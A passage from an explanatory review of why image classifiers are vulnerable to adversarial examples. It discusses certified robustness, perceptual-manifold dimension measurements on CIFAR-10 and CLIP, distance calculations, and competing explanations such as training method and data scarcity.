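Adding the last 2,560 directions to the first 16 doubles ordinary accuracy but raises certified accuracy by only 4 points. These directions contain useful signals that are too small to survive an attack, like the weak features of Tsipras and colleagues. However, the results for the first 512 directions show that a network can do almost as well without them. The experiment does not show that standard networks rely on these weak signals when the stronger ones are also available.

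1-Lipschitz networks have enough capacity to reach high certified accuracy on this amount of data. With enough training and no random cropping or flipping of the images, one reached almost perfect certified accuracy on the training set even at a radius of 1, seven times the usual radius. It did much worse on test images at every radius. Prach and Lampert also designed one architecture that they could train for either clean or certified accuracy. With one setting of the loss, it had 93.2% clean and 0% certified accuracy, and with another, it had 76.8% clean and 61.7% certified accuracy.

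### The inputs that a network assigns to a class

Attacks test a network on inputs close to real images. Salvatore and colleagues instead studied the set of all images that a network assigns to a class, such as "cat", with probability above 0.9. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for the class.

To draw a sample from the set, they start with an image of uniform random noise and change it in small steps that raise the probability of "cat", keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. They stop when the probability passes 0.9. From many such samples they calculate the participation ratio,

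(λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²),

where the λs are the variances of the samples along d perpendicular directions. If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is k. They also estimate dimension by comparing each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, which become almost equal in high dimension. For sets as large as these, the neighbour method gives only a lower limit.

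For a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean and 0% robust accuracy, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, and the neighbour method gave at least 500. For the natural images of a class, the two measures were about 10 and 20. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that the network's "cat" set fills so much of the space that any image lies close to it, and they propose that this is why adversarial examples arise.

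The figure of 3,060 largely reflects the sampling method. The starting noise already varies equally in every direction, and a million images of untouched noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063. The samples still look like noise because a small change is enough to make the standard network confident. The measurement therefore shows that almost any noise image lies near the "cat" set, but it is weaker evidence about the set's overall shape. Strictly, the set has all 3,072 dimensions for any network with continuous outputs, since a small enough change to an image with a probability above 0.9 leaves the probability above 0.9.

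Among 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to more than 70%, the more robust networks had lower-dimensional sets, down to a participation ratio of about 250 and a neighbour estimate of about 150. As dimension fell, the squared ℓ2 distance from the starting noise to the sampled image rose from near zero to about 600. Starting from natural images gave similar but slightly shorter distances. Most samples looked like noise even for robust networks, but a network with 71.07% robust accuracy produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer. Its sets for those classes had participation ratios of only 80 to 140.

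These trends are partly linked. Samples that barely move from the noise keep its even spread, so a short distance tends to produce a high dimension by construction. The threshold is also stricter for robust networks, which typically assign correctly labelled photographs a probability of 60% to 70%, while standard networks often assign 95% or more. Lower confidence could therefore explain some of the decline in dimension.

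### Distance to an ellipsoid

A calculation by Salvatore and colleagues shows how dimension can affect distance. They model a class as a filled k-dimensional ellipsoid with a random centre in the d-dimensional unit cube. A random input differs from the centre by an amount with variance 1/6 in each coordinate. The ellipsoid doesn't extend in d − k directions, which together contribute (d − k)/6 to the squared distance. In the other k directions the input is typically √(k/6) from the centre, and the ellipsoid covers part of that distance. The expected squared distance is therefore about

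(d − k)/6 + max(0, √(k/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's half-axes.

With d = 3,072 and half-axes between 6 and 30, the squared distance from a random point to a 20-dimensional ellipsoid is about 509, nearly the same as the 512 to another random point. For an ellipsoid that extends in all 3,072 dimensions, the reported squared distance is about 50. The formula gives about 11 because it replaces the ellipsoid with a sphere, ignoring the short axes.

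The distance to a set depends on its size as much as its dimension. A ball of radius 1 that extends in all 3,072 directions is still at a squared distance of about 468. Even a squared distance of 50 is an ℓ2 distance of 7, four times the length of the largest change possible in an ℓ∞ attack of size 0.031. The calculation explains why a large set can be close to everything, but not why a trained network's sets are so close to photographs.

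### A vision-language model

Salvatore and colleagues found similar sets in CLIP, which learned to match photographs with captions rather than fixed labels. They defined the set for a caption such as "a photo of a bedroom" as all images whose similarity to the caption is at least 0.6. The set's participation ratio was above 135,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for real photographs of the same kind of scene. A meaningless string of letters gave about the same result as a real caption.

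Training on captions evidently doesn't prevent a network from matching noise to a concept. But ordinary photographs reach a similarity of only about 0.3 with a simple caption, so the set leaves out the images that the caption describes. The experiment doesn't measure how small a change to a photograph would fool CLIP. It is also limited evidence about the large vision-language models of 2026, because CLIP dates from 2021.

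### Gaps between photographs and gaps between regions

A classifier labels every point in the cube, not only photographs, so the regions it assigns to different classes touch, even if it is perfectly robust. If a network's class probabilities are L-Lipschitz, the region where it gives "cat" a probability above 0.9 is at least 0.8/L from the region where it gives "dog" a probability above 0.9, because the probability of "cat" must fall from above 0.9 to below 0.1 between them. This bound depends on L, not on the distance between cat and dog images.

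Robustness depends on the distance from a cat photograph to the nearest point that the network labels as something else. That point can be no farther away than the nearest correctly labelled dog photograph, but it can be much closer. Every CIFAR-10 test image is at least 0.22 in ℓ∞ distance from the nearest training image with a different label, yet the standard network mislabels some point within 0.031 of each test image it labels correctly.

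The low dimension of natural images helps explain how networks trained on separated images can still be fragile. Photographs of a class vary mainly in a few directions, so the training labels provide little information about how the network should respond to movement in thousands of others. Melamed and colleagues proved that networks can be fragile in directions where the data do not vary at all.

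### Which causes fit these observations

Changing only the loss raised the robust test accuracy of one CIFAR-10 architecture from 0% to 49%, and the certified accuracy of another from 0% to 62%. The training method is the best explanation for why the standard network is not robust on its own training images, since other methods produce networks that are robust on most of the same images.

*Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* (Ren, Du and colleagues, 2026) adds a little support. They trained a network one layer at a time, keeping its internal representations of images from different classes farther apart than those of images from the same class. It resisted attacks better than a network trained in the usual way. Their main experiments used only random noise and a one-step attack, on MNIST and greyscale CIFAR-10 images, so a stronger attack might remove much of the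 advantage.

The failures that remain after robust training are consistent with a lack of data. Robustly trained networks are robust on most of their training images, and more examples steadily improve their results on test images. The fading gains from artificial images complicate this explanation. Prach and Lampert did not enlarge the network as they added data, so either the network was too small to use the extra images or the artificial images were less informative than real ones.

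Network size is a weak explanation for fragility on any particular set of images, because existing architectures can fit both the training and test images robustly. Size could still matter for new images, as Li and colleagues conjecture, and no experiment on a finite sample can refute this.

The behaviour of networks away from the data is harder to treat as a separate cause, because a high robust error already means that wrongly labelled points lie close to photographs. Adversarial training changes the labels of such points directly, so it could both improve robustness and shrink the perceptual manifolds without either change causing the other. The 18 networks also differ in architecture, training method and amount of data, and none was trained specifically to have smaller manifolds. Researchers could test the explanation of Salvatore and colleagues by keeping the architecture and data fixed,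 penalising confidence on inputs far from any photograph, and measuring whether attacks on photographs become harder.
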